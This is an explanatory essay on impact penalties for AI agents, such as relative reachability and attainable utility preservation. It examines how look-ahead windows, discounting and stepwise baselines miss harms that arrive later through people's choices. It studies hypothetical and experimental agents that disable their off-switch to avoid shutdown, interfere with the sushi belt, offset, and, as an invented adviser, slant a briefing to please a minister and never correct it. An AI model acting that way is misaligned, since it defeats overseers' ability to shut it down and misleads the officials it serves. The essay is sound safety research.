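# Delayed harms through human choices and the time horizon of reachability-based impact measures

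## How these penalties work and which harms are in question

An impact measure, or impact penalty, is a number that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent leaves its surroundings different from a chosen comparison state. The penalty is meant to help because designers rarely manage to specify everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path, because its reward gives the vase no value.

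Reachability-based impact measures are a family of such penalties that researchers have developed since about 2018. They measure impact by comparing the future states or goals an agent can still attain after acting with those it could have attained otherwise. Breaking a vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole, so the agent incurs a penalty even though nobody told it about vases. These penalties are value-agnostic, meaning designers compute them without information about what people value.

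Damage to public knowledge, or to an institution such as a court or a statistics office, may appear only much later, after officials, voters and employees have made a series of decisions. Whether a penalty detects such damage depends on how far ahead its designers calculate and what they compare the agent's conduct with.

### Reachability and attainable utility

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. One of the available actions is a no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

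Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward that the agent actually receives as

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, b is the baseline (the state used for comparison), d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of that deviation. Subtracting a penalty from the reward still lets the agent do necessary damage. An agent told to make an omelette can break eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds a robot would save by walking through it. A flat prohibition on irreversible acts would rule out both. β has to be chosen by trial. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a value so high that the agent does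 nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to do something useful, though she conceded that this could overshoot the safe range.

The deviation measure d needs a notion of reachability. For two states x and y,

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In words: how surely and how quickly the agent could get from x to y if it tried its best. With γ at 0.99, a state that lies a certain ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at exactly 1, speed stops mattering and R is simply the best achievable probability of ever arriving.

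One could stop there and penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach, using 1 − R(s; b). This "unreachability" measure has a serious flaw. Any irreversible act sends it to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one, and an agent that must do something irreversible for its task has no further reason to be careful. Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state at once:

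RR(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ over all n states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability, over all states, compared with the baseline. Suppose a toy world has ten states and the vase is intact in four of them. If all ten were reachable before, and breaking the vase makes those four permanently unreachable, the undiscounted penalty is 0.4. Because the formula takes the "max" with zero separately for each state, only losses count, and gaining access to some states cannot offset losing access to others.

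Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that it never pursues but whose attainability it tracks. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted reward that the agent could collect on that goal if it began with action a in state s. The penalty is

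AUP(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

which gives the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals, as a share of what it could have achieved after doing nothing. The designers multiply this by a weight that plays the part of β. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, thirty of them by default, and found that as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in their small test worlds. They read this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. If so, protecting arbitrary goals also protects the one the designers meant and failed to write down.

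The absolute value in AUP's formula means that it penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues include gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps more goals attainable than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone would not count the evasion. AUP becomes relative reachability if it has one auxiliary goal for each state ("be here") and penalizes only losses.

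Two features of both formulas matter for institutions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the measures indexical, meaning that they track what the agent itself could attain. What a citizen or a ministry could attain counts only if it affects what the agent could attain. The result also depends on what the designers count as a state. Nobody wants a measure to distinguish situations that differ only in the position of some air molecules, but some people do want it to distinguish a country with reliable unemployment figures from one without them. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure both useful and wholly value-agnostic is probably impossible, and that the description of states should be as coarse as it can be while still capturing the differences people care about. This is a considerable concession, because the choice of states then depends on human preferences.

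### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

The remaining choice is the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance (2026)* observes that this literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a standard for judging performance. The baseline need not be good. It is what would have happened anyway, so the agent is not penalised for it.

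The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. But the world also changes without the agent. Turner and colleagues point out that a starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands, and an agent penalised for every change has a reason to stop other people from making any. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to isolate this effect. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which doesn't involve the sushi. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, though it could from the starting state. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which leaves the person hungry.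 Acting on events unrelated to the agent's task in order to keep the penalty down is called interference.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later formally defined interference. The definition removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty or bonus meant to preserve options. If some policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

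The initial inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. This baseline creates a different problem when a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so after the rescue the world differs from the baseline at every step. A discounted measure keeps penalizing the agent slightly, because the broken-vase states are now a few steps further away than they would have been. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which in general means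 undoing the effect of one's own earlier action to return to the baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, the default includes the rescued vase. The agent is therefore penalized once for moving it, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. A one-step comparison misses effects that arrive later, so the baseline is supplemented with inaction rollouts, which simulate futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward.

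Krakovna and colleagues compared the combinations in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes per run, reducing random exploration to zero over the first 9,000, and averaged results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. They then rescaled the scores so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. A third world, without a belt, tested sensitivity to the size of an effect. In it, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner.

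| Penalty | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | interferes (0) | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, initial inaction | passes | offsets (0) | passes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only, initial inaction | passes | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | jams the box (0) |

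An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so the bad behaviour in those two worlds came from the penalty. The undiscounted version in the third row avoids offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. This version ignores how long a state takes to reach, so the broken vase remains as reachable as before and the agent has nothing to offset. AUP's deviation measure followed the same pattern as relative reachability in most cells, but one discounted variant avoided offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to convergence problems.

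A second set of experiments supports the sushi result. In the 2020 work, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. When this reward includes a baseline, it gives the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments. An agent using a neural-network approximation interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

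The vase result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had become less keen on that test because its reward function rewards rescuing the vase but doesn't penalize smashing it afterwards, so the result is partly due to the task reward. She had also come to think that some offsetting is desirable, such as when an agent cleans up after itself. All the tests gave the agent a perfect model of what the no-op would lead to, and the vase episodes ran for 20 steps, so the results show which incentives each formula creates under perfect prediction and over short horizons.

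### Harm that passes through people's choices

The delays in these worlds are mechanical. The belt moves one square at a time, and the simulation's rules make the diner at the end eat whatever arrives. Krakovna and colleagues give an even clearer example in the 2020 paper, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase stays whole for a few seconds but is already certain to break, and a designer needs only a model of falling objects to penalize the agent at the moment it lets go.

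Human-mediated harm occurs only if people make further choices after the agent has acted. The definition doesn't depend on the length of the delay, which may be as short as the vase's fall or last for years.

People can refuse to act. An official may read a misleading memo and do nothing with it. The agent's act then changes the probability of harm without determining whether the harm occurs, so any penalty has to use the difference between the probability of harm with the act and the probability without it. Neither can be derived from a law of physics.

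People can also reverse a decision, although reversal seldom restores everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for its own classification of AI agents' actions and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A memo fails the last condition as soon as its recipient opens it. Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and repealing a bad law does not bring back the specialists who resigned because of it.

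Harms that pass through human choices can also spread, unlike the harm of breaking a vase, because people copy each other. If one ministry gets away with a cut, the next may follow its example. This makes the eventual size of such a harm hard to bound from the first act alone, and hard to notice in any single case. *Visibility into AI Agents (2024)* warns that the negative impacts of AI agents may be delayed and diffuse. It gives the example of hiring, where the worst consequences may be visible only in how companies in aggregate use agents to choose staff.

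Human-mediated harm is easily confused with two related ideas. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, separate physical side effects, such as the broken vase, from epistemic ones, which are unintended changes to what others know or believe. A change of belief often begins a human-mediated harm, but it can happen immediately and have no further effect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI (2024)* distinguishes process harms, which lie in the manipulation itself, from outcome harms, which result from what the persuaded person goes on to do. Human-mediated harm through persuasion is an outcome harm, so it does not require deceit, because honest argument can also lead someone to make a damaging decision.

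### The adviser and the statistics office

The argument from here on uses an invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. On day 0 an AI adviser sends a ministry a slanted briefing that makes the national statistics office look wasteful. Over the following months the ministry cuts the office's budget and experienced statisticians leave. On day 1,000 parliament votes on whether to abolish the office as an independent body. Abolition would make 20% of the counted states, those in which the country has trustworthy official figures, permanently unreachable, even for an adviser trying its best to restore them.

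Had the adviser sent nothing, the chance of abolition would have been 2%. With the briefing it is 12%. Assume that the agent can reach every other state with certainty in either case, and ignore discounting. Just after the vote, each of the affected states is then reachable with probability 0.98 in the world without the briefing and 0.88 in the world with it, a loss of 0.10. Only a fifth of all states suffer that loss, so relative reachability, as an average over all of them, gives an expected penalty of

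0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

For comparison, an agent that could abolish an office that would otherwise certainly have survived would incur a penalty of 0.20. Whether a penalty of 0.02 deters the adviser depends on β and on what the adviser gains by slanting the briefing. With β at 10, sending the briefing reduces its reward by 0.2 units, so it will still send the briefing if it gains more than that from pleasing the minister.

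The calculation averages over the random outcomes in each world before comparing the two worlds. Drawing one random future for each world independently and then comparing them would give a slightly higher figure, about 0.024, because the formula adds a penalty when only the briefed parliament abolishes the office but subtracts nothing when only the unbriefed one does. The choice of inaction baseline makes no difference yet, because the briefing is the adviser's first action, so "nothing since the start" and "nothing instead of the last action" describe the same world.

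The 0.02 is the figure for day 1,000, however. On day 0 the two worlds differ only by one document in a minister's inbox. The office is open and staffed, so a comparison of what the adviser could reach that afternoon shows practically no loss.

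## The objection from limited look-ahead and discounting

The comparison on day 0 shows so little because relative reachability and AUP are both calculated as if the agent will, from the next step on, do whatever most helps it attain the state or goal in question. As long as the agent could still prevent a harm, nothing counts as lost, even if the agent never prevents it.

### What the adviser could still do

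Suppose one of the adviser's auxiliary goals gives one unit of reward for every day on which the country has trustworthy official figures. Just after sending the briefing, the adviser could get the most reward from that goal by writing to the minister the next morning to withdraw the briefing and supply the correct costs. If a prompt correction would bring the chance of abolition back to 2%, the briefing has barely reduced the reward attainable on that goal. The adviser never sends the correction, because its real task is to please the minister, but the formula has no term for what the adviser will do.

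Relative reachability has a further gap, because R(x; y) only measures reaching a state once. The office is open on day 0, so the adviser can reach states with trustworthy figures almost immediately. R(x; y) is therefore high for those states, even though they become unreachable three years later.

The optimism comes from Turner and colleagues treating reward design as a repeated game, in which designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers then correct their mistakes and supply a new one. In that game, it matters whether the agent can still do the right thing once someone asks for it. A factory robot that has gone to the wrong place but broken nothing can go somewhere else. This defence works if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be corrected. But a slanted briefing gives the minister no reason to ask for a correction, and parliament may have voted by the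 time the damage is plain.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that AUP is limited because it tracks only the agent's own options. Under such a measure, the same briefing looks less harmful, for longer, when a more capable agent sends it. An adviser persuasive enough to win over parliament on the eve of the vote would still have lost almost none of its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals by day 999, whereas a less persuasive adviser would have lost some of it months earlier.

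### The off-switch example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within its first two time steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can collect a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step. After that idle step the agent still has one chance to disable the switch, and the best policy for staying on takes it. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty before scaling is

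1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

With γ at 0.996, the two values are 250 and 249, so the penalty is 1. It may even be zero, because the definition of the goal implies that the idle step also gives a reward of 1, which would make waiting worth 250 as well. If the agent really did nothing, however, it would be shut down, and a comparison with shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

The essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, which covers the same experiments informally, explains that the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting a moment and then, very often, disabling it anyway, and that the two sides are "the same, basically".

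To test this, Turner and colleagues built a gridworld called Correction, one of five in their experiments. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but it can't get there before it is shut down unless it disables the off switch. Disabling the switch subtracts 2 points from a score hidden from the agent, so the best outcome is to accept shutdown with the task unfinished. Episodes in all five worlds last at most 20 steps. Each random auxiliary goal gives every state a value between 0 and 1.

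One version of AUP was model-free, meaning it had no simulator and learned the auxiliary values by trial and error. It trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000, and used the one-step comparison. Most of the other versions planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. To calculate the penalty, they simulated an action followed by inaction up to step 9. The inaction-based versions compared the result with that of inaction throughout.

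The model-free version passed the other four worlds and failed Correction. The penalty was a weak deterrent, as the example with a single auxiliary goal shows. AUP divides the penalty of 1 by 249, the value the agent could have attained after waiting, and multiplies the result by the default weight of 0.67. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore about 0.0027, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when the weight exceeded 1. At that setting, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward, because reaching it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The agent then has no reason to disable the switch, so leaving it alone is not much of a success for the penalty.

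AUP with rollouts and the stepwise baseline passed the tests in all five worlds. AUP with rollouts and the initial inaction baseline also accepted shutdown, but failed the vase test. Rollouts alone did not ensure that an agent accepted shutdown. Relative reachability and a losses-only version of AUP also used rollouts, but both disabled the switch because neither penalises gains.

The evidence conflicts on the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch, which they attributed to the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own learning agent in the same environment and found that it left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

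Turner and colleagues add that the length of the rollout made little difference as long as it was long enough to include the relevant interaction. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a repair that needs only five steps, comparing "disable, then wait four steps" with "wait five steps". In Correction, which has about 19 states, the relevant interaction is a shutdown two steps away, which a designer can see from the map. In the adviser's case, it is a vote on day 1,000 that may not yet be scheduled when the adviser writes its briefing.

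### How an inaction rollout works

For the adviser, a rollout begins with two simulated worlds, one in which it has just sent the briefing and one in which it has done nothing. In both, the simulated adviser then stays idle while everyone else carries on. Officials read their post, the ministry sets budgets and statisticians look for other jobs. The designers then calculate reachability or attainable utility from the resulting states.

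Enforced idleness removes the optimism during the rollout, because the simulated adviser cannot send its correction. But at the last simulated state, the calculation again assumes the best available policy. A rollout therefore counts a harm in full only if the agent can no longer undo it when the rollout ends.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to using rollouts in which the agent does nothing after an action. An agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a rollout, so the simulation may show a fall that would never happen. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy.

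For an adviser, the assumption can make the rollout overstate or understate the harm. If the adviser sends a one-sided note and would have sent the full accounts the next day, the rollout leaves out the accounts and overstates the harm. If the note is the first of twenty slanted ones, the rollout leaves out the other nineteen and understates the harm.

Designers must also decide which simulated states to compare. Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds only at the ninth future step. With one step per day, the adviser's look-ahead window ends on day 9. If the briefing has by then changed nothing that affects what the adviser could attain, the penalty is zero, however bad the vote turns out. This method can also miss damage inside the window. An office that closes on day 3 and reopens on day 8 may look the same in both worlds on day 9.

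Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the differences at all future steps. For each state or goal, they calculate a rollout value

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps and V(sₖ) is the reachability of the chosen state, or the attainable reward on the chosen goal, from there. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then uses the difference between the rollout values with and without the action. There is no last step, so a vote on day 1,000 is at least included in the sum.

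Computing such a sum requires a model of everything that happens while the agent is idle. Krakovna and colleagues use a recursive shortcut that assumes a deterministic environment. They could not apply it to the off-switch world, where that assumption is false. The assumption would also be false for a parliament.

The version of AUP that moved beyond small gridworlds did not use rollouts. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes tests in SafeLife, a benchmark of randomly generated worlds with perhaps millions of states per level. A standard learning agent with no model of the world received a penalty based on one random auxiliary goal and completed most levels without side effects. This result is impressive for damage that happens near the agent and shows up quickly, but it is not evidence about late effects. A later note in the essay also includes the caveat that effects far from the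 agent, such as across the world, may not show up in its auxiliary values.

### How much weight a late harm keeps

The discounted sum includes the vote, but at a much reduced weight. Suppose an action makes no difference to V for the first D steps of the rollout and then lowers it permanently by an amount L. The first D terms cancel when one rollout value is subtracted from the other, which leaves

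(1 − γ) · L · (γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + …)

The series in brackets sums to γᴰ/(1 − γ). The factors of 1 − γ cancel and the difference is

γᴰ · L

A permanent loss that begins D steps ahead therefore keeps only γᴰ of its weight. For a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, γᴰ is 98% when γ is 0.99, so discounting was little cause for concern in the toy worlds. If the loss ends at step E, it keeps an even smaller fraction, γᴰ − γᴱ.

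For the adviser, L averages 0.02 over all states and D is 1,000 days.

| Method, with one step per day | Share of weight kept | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 0.02 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.00036 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 |
| Comparison on day 9 only | 0 | 0 |

With β at 10, the undiscounted penalty took 0.2 units off the adviser's reward. With γ at 0.996, it takes off 0.0036 units, so even a slight gain from pleasing the minister makes the briefing worthwhile. At this discount, the briefing incurs the same penalty as immediately and permanently losing one state in about 2,750.

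To restore the penalty to 0.2 units by raising β, the designers would need a β of about 550, which would also multiply the penalty for every immediate effect. An action that immediately and permanently closed off 1% of states would incur a penalty of 5.5 units instead of 0.1. An adviser under that β would probably do very little, and a vote in year six would still add almost nothing to its penalty.

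A better argument for discounting is that forecasts get worse further into the future, so distant effects deserve less weight. In this example, though, the expected penalty of 0.02 already accounts for the low probability of abolition. Multiplying by γᴰ reduces it again only because the vote is late. A discount would make sense as a correction for probabilities that the designers don't trust, but then its size should depend on how bad their forecasts are, and nobody chose 0.996 on that basis. Turner and colleagues used it as their default, and their agents did best near that value in the world with the box. Much lower values raised the penalty for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on whatever was next to the agent.

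### The length of a time step

A discount factor applies per step, and the formulas do not specify how long a step lasts. This hardly matters in a gridworld, where a step is one move. But in a ministry, the step length the designers choose determines how far ahead the penalty effectively extends, even if they chose it for another reason, such as to match how often the software runs.

Here is the same briefing and the same vote, with γ fixed at 0.996 and only the length of the step changing.

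| One step lasts | Steps until the vote | Share of weight kept | Expected penalty | A 9-step window ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 24,000 | about 10⁻⁴² | practically 0 | 9 hours |
| One day | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.00036 | 9 days |
| One week | 143 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 9 weeks |
| 30 days | 33 | 0.87 | 0.017 | 270 days |

With a discount factor of 0.996, an effect loses half its weight every 173 steps. That is about a week if each step is an hour, and more than three years if each step is a week. A nine-step window would include the vote only if each step lasted at least 112 days.

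Designers can correct for this by setting a daily discount factor and converting it to the length of the agent's time step. A daily factor of 0.996 is equivalent to an hourly factor of 0.996^(1/24), or about 0.99983, and a weekly factor of about 0.972. This keeps the horizon the same in calendar time, but designers still have to choose that horizon. Copying a default discount factor from a gridworld experiment would set it arbitrarily.

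The problem is worse for language models, where a step may be a single exchange. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP for an assistant that cannot observe the whole state of the world. Its penalty is the average change, over one step, in the assistant's expectations for a set of auxiliary values. A briefing that a minister has just opened barely changes those expectations, unless a designer has written an auxiliary value that already forecasts the vote. A separate truthfulness score would catch a false briefing but not a slanted selection of true facts, because it gives full marks whenever every sentence is true.

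Nayebi also discusses the multi-step case, which applies the penalty at each round and discounts later rounds. The proofs assume that the underlying signals are reliable. According to Nayebi, impact signals of this kind work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. Four thousand tokens is a few pages of text, which the briefing and the minister's reply might fill 1,000 days before the vote.

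### Two discount factors

Krakovna and colleagues use two discount factors, so the word "undiscounted" can mislead. When they call relative reachability undiscounted, they mean only that γᵣ, the discount within reachability on the steps the agent needs to get to a state, is 1. The γ in the rollout sum still shrinks a difference more the longer after the action it appears.

Lowering γ makes a slow institutional harm count for less, but lowering γᵣ can make it count for more, because slow repair then counts as a loss. In a variant of the example, the adviser could get the office refounded after abolition, but only after ten years of trying its best. With γᵣ at 1, the office's trustworthy figures remain fully reachable and abolition incurs no penalty, because the delay doesn't reduce reachability. With γᵣ at 0.99 per day, their reachability after abolition is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the penalty is almost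 the same as if the office could never be refounded.

The version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested has no separate rollout discount, because it compares the two worlds at only one step. Its γ is part of the auxiliary values and sets how much the agent's later prospects count from that step onward. A higher γ gives more weight to what happens after day 9, but the auxiliary values are still calculated as if the adviser will do its best for each auxiliary goal from day 9 onward. That includes sending the correction, which the adviser never actually sends.

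## The objection from comparing each step with doing nothing

With the stepwise inaction baseline, recalculating the impact penalty at every step doesn't catch a harm that the day 0 calculation missed, even when the vote is near. By then, the briefing has already happened in both of the worlds being compared.

### Why past acts drop out

On day 0, the stepwise baseline compares a world with the briefing to a world without it. On day 1, it compares the adviser's action that day with doing nothing, and the minister already has the briefing in both worlds. If the adviser does nothing on day 1, the two worlds are identical and the penalty is zero, whatever the adviser did on day 0.

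Turner and colleagues wanted the stepwise baseline partly because it removes the incentive to offset and guarantees that an idle agent receives no penalty. They also point out that every baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the world in a condition that suits the designers' real goal. For a starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was in order when someone switched the agent on. For the stepwise baseline, it is that other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does. The stepwise baseline is meant to leave room for the responses of other agents, such as humans.

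That assumption suits a factory where a foreman puts things right after the robot has moved them, but not human-mediated harm, where the human response causes the damage. The ministry responds to the briefing by cutting the budget, and from the next day the smaller budget counts as normal.

When doing nothing would lead to a bad outcome, the comparison can also miss new damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash at the next bend if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the briefing had made abolition certain, the adviser could then drive out the remaining statisticians without much further penalty, since they would lose their posts even if it did nothing more.

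### A 365-day window

Suppose the designers use inaction rollouts with a look-ahead window of 365 days, which is long compared with the nine steps in the gridworlds. The adviser sends the briefing on day 0 and does nothing more about the statistics office.

| Day of calculation | Window ends | Chance of abolition after the adviser's actual conduct | Chance had it idled that day | Is the vote in the window? | Penalty for abolition |
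|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | day 365 | 12% | 2% | no | 0 |
| 300 | day 665 | 12% | 12% | no | 0 |
| 635 | day 1,000 | 12% | 12% | yes | 0 |

On day 0 the two futures differ, but the rollouts stop 635 days before the vote. From day 635 the rollouts include the vote, but both start after the ministry has read the briefing and cut the budget. The expected penalty of 0.02 therefore never appears.

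The briefing may still incur some penalty for its earlier effects. By day 365 the office may have lost staff only in the world where the briefing was given. Relative reachability doesn't penalize this loss while the office is still open. AUP penalizes it to the extent that the adviser could no longer repair the damage. If the adviser's best efforts from day 365 onward could bring the chance of abolition no lower than 5%, the penalty would reflect a rise of three percentage points, although the real rise is ten.

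With the stepwise baseline, a window of a given length covers only harms that occur within that time of the act that causes them. Waiting doesn't help, because the starting point of both futures moves forward with the window. With the initial inaction baseline, the same 365-day window would include the abolition from day 635 on, because the briefing would never have happened in one of the two worlds. With the stepwise baseline and a 1,000-day window, the calculation on day 0 would give 0.02. The measure misses the harm only when designers combine the stepwise baseline with a window that is too short.

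### What the penalties add up to

To see how much of this is due to the baseline itself, we can assume the designers have a perfect model and use no window or discount, then add up all the penalties the agent receives. The derivation below is not a published result, but it follows directly from the definition of the baseline.

For a given state or auxiliary goal, and a fixed date by which every effect has occurred, let W_j be the expected reachability of the state, or the expected attainable reward on the goal, on that date if the agent takes its first j actions and then does nothing. W_0 is the value if the agent never acts, and W_n is the value after all n of its actions.

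The stepwise baseline compares "j actions, then nothing" with "j − 1 actions, then nothing". Counting losses as positive and gains as negative, the penalty for action j is therefore W_(j−1) − W_j. Over the whole episode, these penalties add up to

(W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_(n−1) − W_n) = W_0 − W_n

Every intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Their difference compares never acting with everything the agent did, which is the same comparison the initial inaction baseline makes. If events depend on chance, the same holds on average. Under these conditions, the stepwise baseline counts the whole harm, and counts each part when the agent takes the action that causes it.

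This also answers the worry that the inaction rollout for the first of twenty slanted notes leaves out the other nineteen. Suppose each note raises the chance of abolition by half a percentage point, so that all twenty raise it from 2% to 12%. The adviser then incurs a penalty of 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001 when sending each note, and 0.02 for all twenty, the same as for the single briefing.

This result depends on adding up every penalty, however small. To avoid penalizing ordinary office work, a designer might ignore any penalty below 0.002. None of the twenty notes would then be penalized, so the total penalty would be zero for the same damage.

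Rescaling also distorts the sum, because AUP divides each penalty by a number that grows with what the agent can attain. Suppose this number starts at 1 and doubles after the tenth note because the minister has come to rely on the adviser. The first ten notes incur penalties of 0.001 each and the last ten 0.0005 each, for a total of 0.015 instead of 0.02. An adviser that gains influence is therefore penalized less for the same harm later on.

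Errors in the model do the most damage because nothing corrects them. Suppose that on day 0 the model wrongly predicts that the minister will ignore the briefing, so W_1 looks the same as W_0 and the penalty is zero. On day 300 the ministry publishes its cuts, and the model's estimate of the chance of abolition is now 12%. That revision enters both futures calculated on day 300, so the adviser's penalty is still zero. The terms cancel only if W_1 has the same value in both brackets. Here the first bracket uses a chance of 2% and the second uses 12%, and no penalty includes the ten-point difference.

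A finite window fails in the same way, because the first bracket describes the world on day 365 and a later one describes it on day 1,000. A discount also fails, because it gives the vote little weight on day 0 and nearly full weight on day 999, when it no longer makes a difference. The baseline gives designers only one chance to predict the harm, at the moment of the act, and makes no use of what they learn later, though it does not by itself leave the harm uncounted. This is acceptable for a falling vase, because a simulator can immediately predict what will happen to it, but most of the useful evidence about a vote almost three years away arrives after the act.

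### Paying once and never repairing

Counting the whole harm at the moment of the act causes a problem even when the forecast is right. Krakovna gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for driving to the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default, so doing nothing means driving on. Further along there is a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road.

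When the agent accelerates, it receives a penalty because the car hits the pedestrian in the inaction rollout, and it receives this penalty whether or not it later brakes. As it approaches the light, running over the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no penalty, while stopping probably would. The initial inaction baseline compares the car with one that never moved, so the agent has a reason to stop.

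No value of β makes driving and then stopping at the light the best plan, although that is what everybody wants. If the reward for arriving exceeds the penalty, the agent sets off, incurs the penalty, and then has no reason to lose time by braking. If the penalty is larger, the agent never sets off.

Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and the wind may then blow in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Closing the door is a form of offsetting that people want. They conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem, since the stepwise baseline removes the good kind along with the bad. Krakovna has proposed alternative baselines to restore the good kind.

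The adviser's equivalent of closing the door is sending a correction. Suppose its rollouts run past the vote, so it receives the full penalty of 0.02 for the briefing on day 0. Suppose also that a correction on day 1 would bring the chance of abolition back to 2%. The correction's effect on the penalty depends on how the formula treats gains.

| How the formula treats changes | Penalty for the briefing | Penalty for the correction | Total |
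|---|---|---|---|
| Gains cancel losses | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Only losses count | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gains and losses both count | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Relative reachability normally counts only losses, so the adviser gets no credit for the correction. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so before any rescaling it penalizes the correction as much as it penalized the briefing. Sending the correction will also annoy the minister, so under either measure the adviser has reason not to send it.

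The version in the first row, which makes the sum above exact, would reward the correction. But it would also reward the agent for preventing losses of options that it did not cause. In the sushi belt example, the agent would be rewarded for taking the dish from the diner.

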